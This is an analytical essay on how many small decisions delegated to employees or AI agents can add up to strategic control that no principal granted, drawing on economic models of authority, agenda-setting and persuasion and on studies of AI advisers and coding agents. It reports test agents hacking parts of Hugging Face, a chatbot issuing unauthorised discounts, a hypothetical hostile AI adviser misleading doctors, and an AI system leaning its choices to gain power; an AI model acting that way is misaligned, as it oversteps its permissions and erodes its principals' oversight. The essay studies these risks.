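# Do many small delegated decisions add up to strategic control nobody granted?

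## What it means to gain control without being given it

To delegate is to hand decisions to another party, as governments do with agencies, boards with managers, and commanders with officers in the field. Firms and individuals now also delegate to AI agents, which are AI systems that take several steps towards a goal a user has set. Delegators usually hand over the small decisions and keep the large ones. Drift of authority occurs when effective control gradually moves to the party making the small decisions, although nobody with the right to transfer that control has decided to do so.

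Two terms name the parties. The principal is the person or body entitled to decide, who hands some decisions to another. The delegate is whoever or whatever decides on the principal's behalf: a subordinate, a written rule, a program or an AI agent. (Economists call the delegate an "agent", which invites confusion now that software goes by the same name.)

### The firm with two foundries

An imaginary firm makes pumps and buys its castings from two foundries. The head of purchasing is the principal. Her assistant compares quotes and places the orders one at a time. The example is the same whether the assistant is a junior employee or an AI agent. The first foundry is clearly the better choice for about a third of the orders, and the second is for another third. For the rest, a sensible buyer could choose either, and the assistant picks the first, perhaps because that foundry answers messages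 faster.

So the first foundry ends up with two thirds of the work. It makes moulds for the firm's parts, its staff learn to read the firm's drawings, and its quotes improve. The second foundry sells its idle furnace time to other customers. After three years, only the first foundry can deliver most of the parts on time, and the firm pays what that foundry asks.

In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) described how equipment and skills built up for one customer lose value in any other use. As a result, many bidders may compete for the first contract, but only a few parties may be left to bargain over its renewal. Some of this dependence is visible from the start, and some grows during the contract, as when staff learn by doing. Williamson focused on how firms protect themselves by signing longer contracts or buying the supplier, and a firm that foresees the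 dependence can do either. The pump maker did neither, because nobody there looked at the orders as one decision.

Each order was a tactical decision, a choice about how to carry out a course already set. Whether to rely on a single supplier is a strategic decision, meaning a choice of goal, course or acceptable risk that limits many later choices. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) adds a third tier below the tactical one for "operational" decisions, which are the most routine and procedural. The two lower tiers can be grouped together when the question is who sets the course. A decision is strategic because of how much it limits later choices, regardless of its price or the rank of the person signing, so a long run of cheap decisions made by junior staff can add up to a strategic one.

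In close cases, the pump maker's assistant had a lean, a steady tendency towards one of several defensible options. The firm ended up in lock-in, where earlier choices have made it too costly to change course.

On paper, the head of purchasing kept all her authority, since she could have cancelled any order on any day. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the recognised right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what is decided, whoever holds the right. They observe that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. Likewise, a country's president controls only a small number of the decisions that the executive branch makes. In their mathematical model, the gap between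 formal and real authority comes from information. A superior who knows much less than her subordinate does better to accept the subordinate's proposal than to guess at an alternative.

A principal who had to keep real authority over every decision would have no reason to delegate. One benefit of delegation, according to Aghion and Tirole, is that subordinates show initiative when they have some control. Delegation becomes a problem when real authority over tactical decisions also gives subordinates real authority over a strategic one.

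### A working test

Authority has drifted to a delegate if a delegate with different leanings would have changed the overall course, and no one entitled to choose that course knowingly left the choice to the delegate.

The pump maker's case meets both conditions. If the assistant had favoured the second foundry in the close cases, the firm would have ended up dependent on that foundry, and if it had alternated, both foundries would probably have stayed in business. So the assistant's tendency to favour one foundry made the difference, and nobody had asked it to choose the firm's long-term supplier.

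If the first foundry had been a tenth cheaper on nearly every order, any competent assistant would have made the firm just as dependent on it, whatever the assistant did in the few close cases. The head of purchasing would have been just as surprised, but the assistant would not have gained control of anything, because prices would have determined the outcome. The first half of the test excludes cases like this one, which are probably common, since a bad outcome under delegation is easily blamed on the delegate.

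The second half depends on the word "knowingly". The head of purchasing may have seen and signed every order, but she did not know that together they would settle the firm's supplier for the next ten years, so she did not knowingly approve that outcome. The case is harder if she notices in the second year and does nothing. If the second foundry would still take the work, she has now chosen the course herself, and it is no longer drift. If the firm is already locked in, her consent counts for much less, because refusing would cost more than the firm can bear.

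The test does not depend on whether the shift in control does harm. The pump maker might be better off with one good foundry than with two middling ones, and the head of purchasing might have picked the same foundry if asked, but control would still have moved. The override rate, which is the share of a delegate's proposals that the principal rejects or changes, cannot replace the test. A rate of one in fifty could equally mean that an assistant understands exactly what the firm wants or that a manager signs without reading.

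The first condition is hard to test because it depends on what would have happened with a different delegate, and a firm has only one history. We can't tell from the pump maker's order book how an assistant with the opposite habit would have changed it. Good evidence therefore has to come from comparison: a model in which the lean can vary while everything else stays fixed, an experiment that gives similar people different delegates, or records from organisations that are alike in most respects except how they delegated. When there is only a single history, as with most wars and most government scandals, a finding of drift rests on judgement about what would have happened otherwise.

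### Order, options and pace

The sequence of small decisions can settle a large one. At the pump maker, early orders paid for the moulds that made later orders cheaper, so choices in the first few months mattered far more than identical choices in the third year.

An assistant can also gain control by choosing which options a person sees. The head of purchasing, wary of this, might insist on choosing the supplier herself from a shortlist that the assistant draws up. She makes the final decision, but she won't consider a foundry that the assistant leaves off the list. The assistant's wording can also sway her. If two suppliers quote the same price, describing one as "our established partner" and the other as "a new entrant" can pull her towards one of them. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a study of AI agents in supply chains, treats interpreting and ranking information as a form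 of delegated authority in its own right, even when a person makes the decision that follows.

Speed can also shift control. If orders arrive faster than anyone can study them, the right to refuse an order is only formal. Aghion and Tirole list urgency among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority, and they mention company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved and by then are usually forced to approve it. This can happen without anyone using speed as a tactic. An AI agent that works through the night will produce a morning's worth of finished choices whether or not its user wanted them all at once.

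In practice these routes overlap. A fast delegate makes more early decisions before the first review, and a hurried principal relies more on the shortlist. The routes are still worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. More time for review, for example, does little good if the shortlist is too narrow.

### Errors, open grants and AI systems that seek power

Drift is easy to mistake for a plain error, but checking decisions one at a time, the usual way to catch errors, is a poor way to catch drift. Chin and colleagues cite an Air Canada chatbot that issued discounts against company policy. Anyone who compared the discount with the policy could see the mistake. An error can do lasting damage, but a reviewer who looks at the decision has a fair chance of finding it. The pump maker's reviewer would have found nothing, because every order was defensible.

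An open grant of power is different again, because the principal knowingly hands over the large decision. Leaders of AI companies were already arguing about such a grant in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had by then publicly supported keeping people in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that he distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a particular task from beginning to end.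 The argument was about a deliberate choice, whereas a purchasing assistant falls on the task side of Amodei's distinction, and drift can begin there without anyone proposing that AI should govern.

Finally, drift can be confused with power-seeking, in which an AI system pursues influence or resources for its own ends, against its instructions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists delegation, unauthorised operation and indirect influence through other people as separate ways for an AI system to bring about serious consequences. Unauthorised operation does occur. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's test agents hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports. Whatever drove them, those agents broke into systems that nobody had opened to them,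 and investigators had a breach to look for. In a case of drift, the delegate stays within its permissions the whole time. An AI system that wanted power could use drift as a method, by deliberately leaning one way in its decisions, but evidence of drift is not evidence of that motive, and the two cases might look alike from outside for a long time.

### Why drift needs no intention

Henry Mintzberg's *Patterns in Strategy Formation* (1978), a classic of management research, defines strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions". Researchers can use this definition to identify the strategy an organisation actually followed, then ask separately whether anyone intended it. If strategy had its everyday meaning of a plan made first and carried out afterwards, a delegate could take over a firm's strategy only by plotting to. Mintzberg's programme applied the definition to Volkswagen from 1934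 to 1974 and to the United States government in Vietnam from 1950 to 1973, and it allowed for strategies that came about despite what the leaders intended.

The pump maker had a strategy in this sense, which was to rely on one foundry, and no one had planned it. But an unplanned pattern is not enough to show drift. Mintzberg traced strategies to the interplay of a changing environment and bureaucratic momentum, with leadership mediating between them. Either of those forces can produce a pattern that no delegate's lean contributed to, so the working test is stricter than his definition.

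Some delegates, such as rules and simple programs, have no wishes at all, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) remarks that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that an AI agent without ambition is still a perfect instrument for whoever sets its objective, the actions open to it and the data it relies on, so the people who configure the agent hold more control than their formal authority gives them. In the foundry example, a software vendor might configure the agent through default settings that give extra weight to quick replies.

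This holds if someone chose the setting with its effects in mind. But a vendor may have copied the default from an earlier product, or the lean may have come out of an AI model's training without anybody knowing it was there. The lean would still steer the firm, but nobody would have gained an instrument for steering it. The working test covers both deliberate and accidental leans because it depends only on what the lean did.

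### Control at one level and not another

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they insist that any claim about control specify who has it and at what level. A principal can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. The pump maker's board, for example, may have lost its say over where the castings come from and still be free to stop making pumps.

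*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator who delegated the writing of code, and much of its technical review, to AI agents. The operator no longer inspected the work line by line, but still decided what went into production, controlled which of the agents' lessons became a lasting part of the project, and kept production data out of the agents' reach. The operator had deliberately given the agents most of the real authority over the code while keeping authority over its consequences. Because AI agents did much of the reviewing, the operator also had to judge how far to trust each review.

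How independently a delegate works is therefore a poor guide to how much it controls. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* distinguishes, for supply chains, between an AI agent's authority, which determines which decisions it may take, and its autonomy, which is how independently it takes them. The software operator's agents had considerable autonomy but no authority to put anything into production. An assistant that asks permission for every order has almost no autonomy, but it may still be choosing the firm's supplier.

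Some writers fear that delegated decisions could add up to control over a whole society, not just a single organisation. The experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considered the delegation of key decisions to AI as one way for people to lose their agency. A finding about one firm does not automatically apply to a society, because the biases of different delegates may cancel out across thousands of firms, but may not if those firms all use the same delegate.

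## Models of a single decision: approving without knowing, and choosing from someone else's list

A delegate can gain real authority over a single decision even though the principal gives up none of her rights. Aghion and Tirole show how in a simple model. A principal and her delegate can carry out at most one project from a set of at least three that look identical at the start. Each project would bring her some profit and him some private benefit, such as perks, new skills or an easier job. Doing nothing is worth zero to both. The worst project would be so bad for either of them that, without knowing which project is which, they would rather do nothing than pick at random.

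The principal and the delegate can both investigate first. With probability E the principal learns what every project is worth, and otherwise she learns nothing. The same is true of the delegate, with probability e. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, though both dislike the effort. An informed principal picks her favourite project, worth B to her, whatever the delegate proposes. If only the delegate is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

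The number α measures how closely the interests of the principal and the delegate align. It is above 0 and at most 1, and at 1 the delegate's favourite project is as good for the principal as her own favourite. In the simplest version, only two projects are worth considering. One gives the principal a benefit of B and the other gives her nothing, and α is the chance that she and the delegate favour the same one.

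Rejecting a proposal she cannot judge would leave the principal with nothing, while approving it brings her αB on average, so she approves. The delegate has real authority whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. Her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where the first part comes from projects she picks herself, the second from projects she approves without knowing, and g(E) is the cost of her effort.

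Suppose an attentive principal has E = 0.6 and her delegate has e = 0.8. An overloaded principal might manage only E = 0.1, while her delegate, with a freer hand, reaches e = 0.95. Before the cost of effort, the results are:

| | E | e | Delegate has real authority | Payoff at α = 0.9 | Payoff at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive principal | 0.6 | 0.8 | 32% | 0.888B | 0.76B |
| Overloaded principal | 0.1 | 0.95 | 85.5% | 0.870B | 0.53B |

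The principal's payoff falls by only 2% when her interests are close to the delegate's, although the delegate now settles most decisions. Above an α of about 0.93, her payoff would rise, because a better-informed delegate leaves fewer occasions when nobody knows enough to act. At α = 0.5, the same shift reduces her payoff by about 30%.

In the model, the principal knows α. A real principal has to estimate it, usually from results. While her interests and the delegate's agree, the results look much the same whether she makes most of the decisions or hardly any. She may discover how much authority has shifted to the delegate only when their interests diverge.

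### Why a busy or hurried principal gives way

The principal investigates until learning slightly more is no longer worth the effort, which gives the condition (1 − αe)B = g′(E), where g′ is the added burden of a little more effort. So she checks more when her stake B is large, and less when the delegate is well informed and shares her interests. The less she checks, the more his own investigation can affect the outcome, so he works harder and becomes better informed. If he shares her interests, this gives her further reason to check less.

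B is the stake in one decision. The pump maker's head of purchasing had little at stake in any single order, so on this reasoning she was right to give each one little attention. But this reasoning leaves out the stake in the whole run of orders. Aghion and Tirole observe that firms very often leave purchasing to their divisions and keep long-term investment decisions at headquarters. That rule sorts decisions by type, so it gives no protection when purchases turn out to have long-term effects.

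In the model of overload, the principal has several subordinates who all draw on the same limited attention. Adding subordinates makes it harder to attend to any one of them, so E falls and their real authority rises. The best-run firm in the model always takes on more people than its principal can comfortably supervise, because subordinates work harder when they expect little interference, and a promise to leave them alone is hard to believe from a principal with time to spare. A principal who overloads herself for this reason has knowingly accepted that subordinates will decide many projects, but she has not thereby agreed to any particular course that their choices might add up to.

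In the model of urgency, the principal starts investigating only after the delegate proposes a product that will become obsolete on a known date, and she loses a day of sales for each day she investigates. The shorter the product's life, the sooner she gives up and approves. If α is high enough, she approves without investigating. A delegate whose proposal would not suit her therefore has a reason to make it late, though lateness might make her suspicious. Aghion and Tirole raise that possibility but don't model it.

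A subordinate may also prefer to keep his principal ignorant. Suppose he gets half of his best possible benefit when she chooses, and would himself be informed 80% of the time. He gains more from real authority than from helping her choose well, so he withholds anything that would make her investigation easier. In the basic model, a delegate she could not overrule would have no such reason to withhold information, so a principal who keeps her veto may lose some of the information she needs to use it.

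She does have one defence. If she knows that some project would lose her money, but not which, she can refuse to approve anything until the delegate proves that his proposal isn't that one. This works only if she can verify his evidence, and he can still choose among the remaining projects.

People who check the work of AI systems face a similar choice about how much effort to make. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model an employee who can do a task herself, give it to an AI system and check the result, or delegate it without checking. In their illustrative figures, she gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI system 65%, and she gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. If the effort of doing the task herself counts as a loss of 2, that option is worth 2.5 to her, while passing on the system's unchecked answer is worth 3.1. An employee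 who is good at spotting errors would do better to delegate and check, but one who is poor at it delegates without checking. The value of her work to her employer, who has more at stake and bears less of the effort, then falls from 6.9 to 4.9.

For any given amount of checking, the employee's payoff in this model rises or falls in a straight line with the share of work she delegates, so her best choice is nearly always to delegate all of it or none. A slight change in her ability or the system's can therefore move her from doing everything herself to delegating everything and checking nothing, without anyone being lazy or deceived. Huang and colleagues also find that a better AI system can make some employees' work less valuable to the employer, because they may stop checking its output.

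### Take-it-or-leave-it offers

So far the principal has given way because she knows too little. A principal who knows everything can also lose influence over the outcome if someone else chooses her options. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analyse an official who wants the largest possible budget and asks voters to accept or reject a single figure. If they reject it, the budget reverts to a fallback set by law.

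Suppose the deciding voter wants a budget of 100 and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If the official's proposal fails, the budget falls back to 60. She finds 140 no worse than 60, so the official, who wants as much as possible, asks for 140 and gets it. He could get 180 with a fallback of 20, but only 105 with a fallback of 95, and he could gain nothing with a fallback of 100 or more. The voter has the same formal right to refuse in every case, but the official's power grows as the fallback drops further below her ideal.

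Romer and Rosenthal describe a highway department that proposes to replace an old bridge. A standard cost-benefit analysis would set the size of the new bridge without regard to the state of the old one, as long as replacing it is worthwhile at all. In their model, voters approve a more expensive replacement when the old bridge is in worse condition. If it is bad enough, they approve a design even though every one of them would prefer something cheaper. By the same logic, budget rules that make every programme start again from zero could strengthen the agencies they are meant to restrain, because the threat of no programme at all makes a large budget easier to accept.

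Romer and Rosenthal also proposed a test. Oregon's school districts needed voters' approval to spend beyond a limit based on what each had spent in 1916, and for many districts that limit was zero. If the theory is right, districts with low limits should spend more than similar districts with high ones. They were still preparing the statistical work, so their 1978 paper establishes a mechanism but doesn't measure its strength.

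In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law fixes the fallback, but a delegate at work can often change it by choosing when to ask. If the pump maker's assistant brings a single quote on the day the castings run out, the head of purchasing must approve it or let the factory sit idle. Her position is the same whether he was scheming or just busy. An earlier deadline or a second quote from someone else would help her. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition between proposers would bring the outcome back to what the deciding voter wants or leave the proposers some of their power.

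### Choosing what evidence to gather

A complete list of options does not protect a principal if someone else decides what she learns about them. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and a prosecutor who always wants a conviction. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, so without further evidence the judge would acquit everyone. The prosecutor chooses which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call, and the law requires him to report the full results.

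The prosecutor's best plan is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that means all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge sees that result, the chance of guilt is exactly one half. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts, and a slightly more accurate investigation would give her a positive reason to. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, knowing that only 30 of those 60 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

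The judge is right in 70 cases, the same number as if she had never seen the evidence and had acquitted everyone. Those 70 now consist of 40 acquittals and 30 convictions. A principal who tracks only how often she is right would see no change, even though the prosecutor has gone from no convictions to 60.

The model assumes that the prosecutor cannot hide or alter a result once he has it. If he could, the judge would trust his reports less. His influence comes from designing the investigation, a stage that is easy to overlook in an office. A purchasing assistant who compares foundries on how fast they reply, and never asks which would still be competitive in three years, may influence the choice even if every figure in the report is correct. Unlike most principals, the judge can see how the investigation was designed, so she can at least work out how much weight to give the prosecutor's evidence.

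### Applying the models to AI advisers

AI systems can shape a list of options before anyone recognizes it as one. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) gives the examples of turning need into a predicted cost and merit into a score. An official who chooses freely among the high scorers has already accepted somebody's definition of merit. For research, *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) counts human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for more checks, and actually overrule the recommendation.

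Narrowing people's options can still improve their decisions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, reports a large 2025 study in which an AI system narrowed people's options to a calibrated subset, and the people and the system together did better than either did alone. The designers had deliberately set how much choice to leave to people, which is very different from a shortlist whose omissions nobody has thought about.

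Researchers disagree about whether an AI adviser resembles the prosecutor. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues that it usually does not, because it gives advice after seeing the facts and cannot commit beforehand to how it will report them. On this view, the better comparison is Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model of "cheap talk", in which an adviser can say anything. Suppose the truth is a number between 0 and 1, and the adviser wants the principal to act on a number 0.12 higher. The principal knows this and discounts what she hears. In the model's most informative outcome, she learns only whether the truth is above or below 0.26. If the adviser's bias were 0.01 instead, it could tell her which of seven ranges contains the truth. A bias the principal knows about gives her less detail, but doesn't push her decisions upward on average.

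*The Compliance Gap* (2026) takes the other side, arguing that training language models on people's approval of their answers shapes what they write towards whatever wins belief, much as the prosecutor shapes his investigation to win convictions. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) likewise uses Kamenica and Gentzkow's framework to measure how well models change opinions. Each side is partly right. Training fixes an adviser's habits before it sees a particular question, which is a kind of commitment. But Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows how the investigation was designed, and Crawford and Sobel's principal knows the size of the adviser's bias. Most users of an AI system know neither, so they cannot make the corrections that protect the principal in both models.

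In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) drop the assumption that the principal knows what the adviser wants. In their example, 40% of patients need a risky treatment. An AI system receives new information that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and reports what share of each group needs treatment. The smaller group contains exactly the patients who need it, but a hostile system reports that nobody in that group does and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report is consistent with what the doctors already know. They treat the entire larger group, none of whom need it.

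The remedy in this model is to limit how many cases the adviser can affect. If only 25% of patients need treatment and the new information separates 1% of all patients from the rest, even a hostile system can cause at most 1% to be treated wrongly. It cannot credibly recommend treating the other 99%, because too few of them need treatment. The protection weakens when close to 50% of patients need treatment, since the system could then justify treating either group. This is a problem for a principal worried about drift, because a delegate's bias matters most in close cases. Hostility is an extreme assumption, though, and a delegate that merely preferred one defensible option would do less damage.

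Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, measured how firmly AI advisers hold to their default recommendations. The "behavioural feasible set" is the range of recommendations a system can produce once its developer has trained it, however the customer words the request. Formally, it contains every mix of recommendations within some distance of the system's default mix, using a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Reversing a recommendation that the system gives 90% of the time requires a distance of at least 0.51, and reversing one that it gives 99% of the time requires at least 1.61.

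Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible answers. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can keep producing and monitor it or stop and find the source. Park asked each system 50 times with neutral wording and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure, from shareholders, a financial crisis and competitors. Where a system had first favoured the cautious or ethical option, Park counted how often pressure switched most of its answers to the other option. This happened in 67% of cases for a small version of Meta's Llama before the training that turns it into an assistant, and in 8.8% after it. The rate was 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and 1.7% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

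A second study asked the two Llama versions to rank the claims of five groups in decisions such as cutting costs. Before training, Llama put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings. After training, it did so in 28%, and the share that put customers first rose from 8% to 42%. The rankings were about as lopsided after training as before.

These results are good evidence that AI advisers have leanings, that developers put them there and that they differ between suppliers. They are weaker evidence about control. Many firms would want an adviser that doesn't relax food safety because a prompt mentions bankruptcy, and a manager who disagrees can still choose the other option. Real authority moves to the adviser only if managers follow its advice, and Park did not study managers. The models Park tested are also small, and newer systems have overtaken them.

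In *AI as Strategist*, Gans (2025) addresses that missing step with what he calls a thought experiment. An AI strategist advises managers, who follow its advice with probability ρ and otherwise use their own judgement. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and the managers' own judgement is right 60% of the time. If ρ = 0.9, the managers choose correctly 78% of the time, and giving the AI formal control would raise this only to 80%. If ρ = 0.3, they choose correctly 66% of the time, so formal control would make a much bigger difference.

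So an AI system needs the least formal authority where people find it most credible, which Gans expects to be in fields with plenty of data. A firm that refuses to let AI make decisions may therefore do little to limit the AI's influence. The same calculation applies to a bad adviser. If the AI strategist were right only half the time and ρ were still 0.9, the managers would be right 51% of the time instead of 60%. Gans assumes rather than measures where AI will earn credibility, so his model can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

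### When deference is harmless

Someone who defers to a better-informed delegate, and can stop at any time, has not obviously lost control of anything. This objection is correct within Aghion and Tirole's model. The principal approves because that is her best choice given what she knows, and she chose how much to know with a correct idea of the delegate's interests. Nothing carries over from one decision to another, so she can pay full attention to the next one if she likes. Since she knowingly left the choice to the delegate, the working test for drift is not met. Aghion and Tirole also describe superiors who build a reputation for overruling subordinates only on important matters, and these superiors grant authority knowingly too.

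Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, examine when a principal can reasonably defer to a delegate. To defer on every possible decision, she needs "total trust", which means that whenever she learns the delegate expects something to be worth at least a certain amount, she comes to expect it to be worth at least that much too. If their values differ, she must also judge the delegate's values to be almost perfectly aligned with hers once she knows how he thinks. The requirements are much looser for a particular kind of decision, where she can do well to defer to a delegate with noticeably different aims if he knows enough more than she does.

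One of their examples concerns bets on rain. The delegate is underconfident and puts the chance of rain at 60% when it is certain to rain and at 40% when it is certain to stay dry. The principal has no idea either way, so whatever the price of the bet, she does at least as well by letting him choose as by choosing without his forecast. But he would refuse a ticket that costs 0.90 and pays 1 if it rains, even when his forecast is 60%. If she saw that forecast, she would know that rain was certain and buy the ticket. So even when she is right to defer to him, she can do better by asking for his forecast and deciding for herself.

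The second part of the objection, that she can withdraw, depends on her finding out when she should. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes that organisations continually adjust an AI system's authority as evidence about the system comes in. This suits a system that forecasts monthly sales, because the firm soon learns the true figure, but it suits the pump maker badly, since nobody there will ever see what the second foundry would have charged after three years of regular orders. The share of proposals she overrules is not much help on its own, because very different situations can produce similar shares. In the two-project version of Aghion and Tirole's model, an attentive principal with a congruent delegate (α = 0.9) overrules 6% of proposals, and an overloaded principal with a much less congruent one (α = 0.5) overrules 5%.

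Withdrawing a delegated decision can also harm the principal. Aghion and Tirole consider a delegate who can start a project without permission and a principal who can stop it later, but only at a loss to herself. She stops it only when letting it continue would harm her more. If stopping a project would lose her 30, she will rationally allow a choice that harms her by 20, and the delegate has real authority over every choice that harms her by less than 30. Park suggests that withdrawal may become harder over time with AI advisers. Firms might hand over their most contentious decisions because a machine's answer ends the argument, and then lose the habit of settling such arguments themselves. Park offers this as a problem for future modelling and has no data on it yet.

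So the objection holds best when the type of decision is limited, results come back quickly, and stopping is easy. It is weaker when the delegate's choices change which decisions come up later. Herrmann and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing the problems a principal would face on her own from those her delegate would face. Even if she would trust him with any given problem, she may be better off not delegating if he is likely to run into worse problems than she would. The head of purchasing could be right to accept her assistant's choice on every order, given the foundries available that day, and still end up worse off, because those orders affect which foundries can bid next year.

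## Models of many decisions: order, lock-in and shared leanings

### An outcome that nobody chose

A series of sensible choices can end badly even when no one has delegated anything. In the 1950s a passenger railway served Ithaca, New York, in all weather. It was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could and took the train only on difficult days. The line could not cover its costs and closed in May 1959, to the dismay of its passengers. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* tells the story, which the Cornell economist Alfred Kahn used in a 1966 essay to illustrate what he called the "tyranny of small decisions".

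Suppose 1,000 residents would each have paid $50 a year to keep a railway line that cost $40,000 a year to run. Together they valued it at $50,000, but each bought only $20 worth of tickets a year, so the line took in $20,000 and closed. Kahn proposed a similar test, asking how much each person would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service going. In the market, people decided only whether to take the train that day, each assuming it would still be running the next week, and never how much they would pledge to keep it.

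Kahn's Ithaca case shows that small decisions can settle a large one that nobody considers. It is not a case of authority drifting to a delegate, because the travellers made their own choices. When a delegate makes all the small decisions, the same slight preference can influence every one of them.

### How a slight lean adds up

Suppose a delegate picks option A 55% of the time in decisions so evenly balanced that a neutral delegate would pick it half the time. Over 100 decisions, the expected result is 55 for A and 45 for B, a surplus of 10. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from their average, is also about 10, and a neutral delegate would give A a surplus of at least 10 by luck in about 18% of such runs. Over 10,000 decisions, the expected surplus is 1,000 and the standard deviation is only about 100, so the surplus is far too large to be luck.

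The surplus grows in proportion to the number of decisions, n, while its standard deviation grows as √n. For this delegate, their ratio is 0.1√n, which reaches 2 after 400 decisions. A delegate that picks A 51% of the time needs 10,000 decisions to reach the same ratio. An AI agent might make that many choices of one kind in days rather than the years an employee might need.

But a surplus is not yet a strategy. After 10,000 decisions A still has only 55% of them, and the principal may not care. The lean matters if something larger depends on the total. Suppose the pump maker's second foundry will keep a production line open for the firm only if it gets at least 48% of the evenly balanced orders. The chance that it closes the line is then:

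| | 100 orders | 10,000 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral assistant | 31% | under 0.01% |
| Assistant who picks the first foundry 55% of the time | 69% | over 99.9% |

With 100 orders, either assistant could cause the firm to lose its second supplier, but with 10,000 the outcome depends almost entirely on which assistant the firm has. The first half of the working test is about this dependence.

Suppose 100 delegates make 100 decisions each, and a coin toss determines whether each delegate chooses A 55% of the time or B 55% of the time. The leans largely cancel, and the typical surplus for one option over the other is about 140 decisions out of 10,000. If the delegates are instead 100 copies of one that leans towards A, the surplus for A is about 1,000. If any two delegates lean the same way 62.5% of the time instead of 50%, the typical surplus rises from about 140 to about 520.

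### Do copies of one AI system lean the same way?

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested how far copies of an AI agent converge. They asked two agents that write and run code, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. To answer this, analysts have to decide which countries to include, how to measure immigration and which statistical method to use. Each agent answered the question 20 times, with identical instructions and no memory of earlier attempts. The researchers compared the agents with 20 of the 73 human teams that had previously studied the same survey data.

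The copies' analyses differed. Claude Code ran about 53 analyses per attempt, Codex about 18 and the human teams about 16. Alizadeh and colleagues recorded 174 choices for each analysis and scored the similarity of every pair, from 0 for no shared choices to 1 for identical ones. The median score was about 0.45 for both the human teams and Claude Code, but 0.70 for Codex. They conclude that Codex matched the diversity of the human teams. Codex did run about as many analyses as the human teams, but its analyses were more similar to one another.

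The two agents also shared some leanings. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern European countries, compared with 10% of Claude Code's attempts and 5% of Codex's. The two agents' analyses resembled each other (0.55) more than they resembled the human teams' (0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex). A principal who buys from two suppliers to get independent judgements may therefore get less independence than she expects.

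None of this changed the answer much. Most analyses in all three groups found no clear effect, and few attempts supported the hypothesis. But when the researchers told the agents to select whichever defensible results best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code supported it in 18 of 20 attempts, up from 2, although its estimates barely moved. Codex went from 3 to 5. So one sentence in shared instructions can push copies of one system toward the same conclusion while hardly affecting another system.

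The study covers one research question, and its AI agents worked alone, so it can't show how often copies would lean the same way in purchasing or hiring. But under that one instruction, Claude Code's attempts varied greatly in their methods and hardly at all in their verdicts, which suggests that a principal should measure how similar her AI agents are on the choice that matters to her.

### When each choice improves the next

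So far, each decision has had no effect on later ones. But at the pump maker, each order improved the first foundry's next quote. Economists call this increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more attractive the more often people choose it.

The simplest model is an urn with one red ball and one black ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The probability of drawing two reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3, or one third. Two blacks have the same probability, and one of each accounts for the remaining third. After two draws, the urn is therefore equally likely to hold one, two or three red balls. Mailler (2023), in *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn*, proves that after any number of draws, every possible number of red balls is equally likely. Over time the share of red settles, but it may do so anywhere between 0% and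 100%. In one urn out of five, it ends up below 10% or above 90%.

Early draws have the most influence. The first draw moves the share of red from one half to either one third or two thirds, and the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point.

Mailler also explains that the urn's draws follow exactly the same pattern as tosses of a biased coin whose bias someone picked at random beforehand. If a delegate has chosen A 70% of the time, it may have leaned towards A from the start, or it may have started with no lean and become more likely to choose A after a few early choices happened to favour it. Someone looking for drift can't tell which happened from the record of choices alone.

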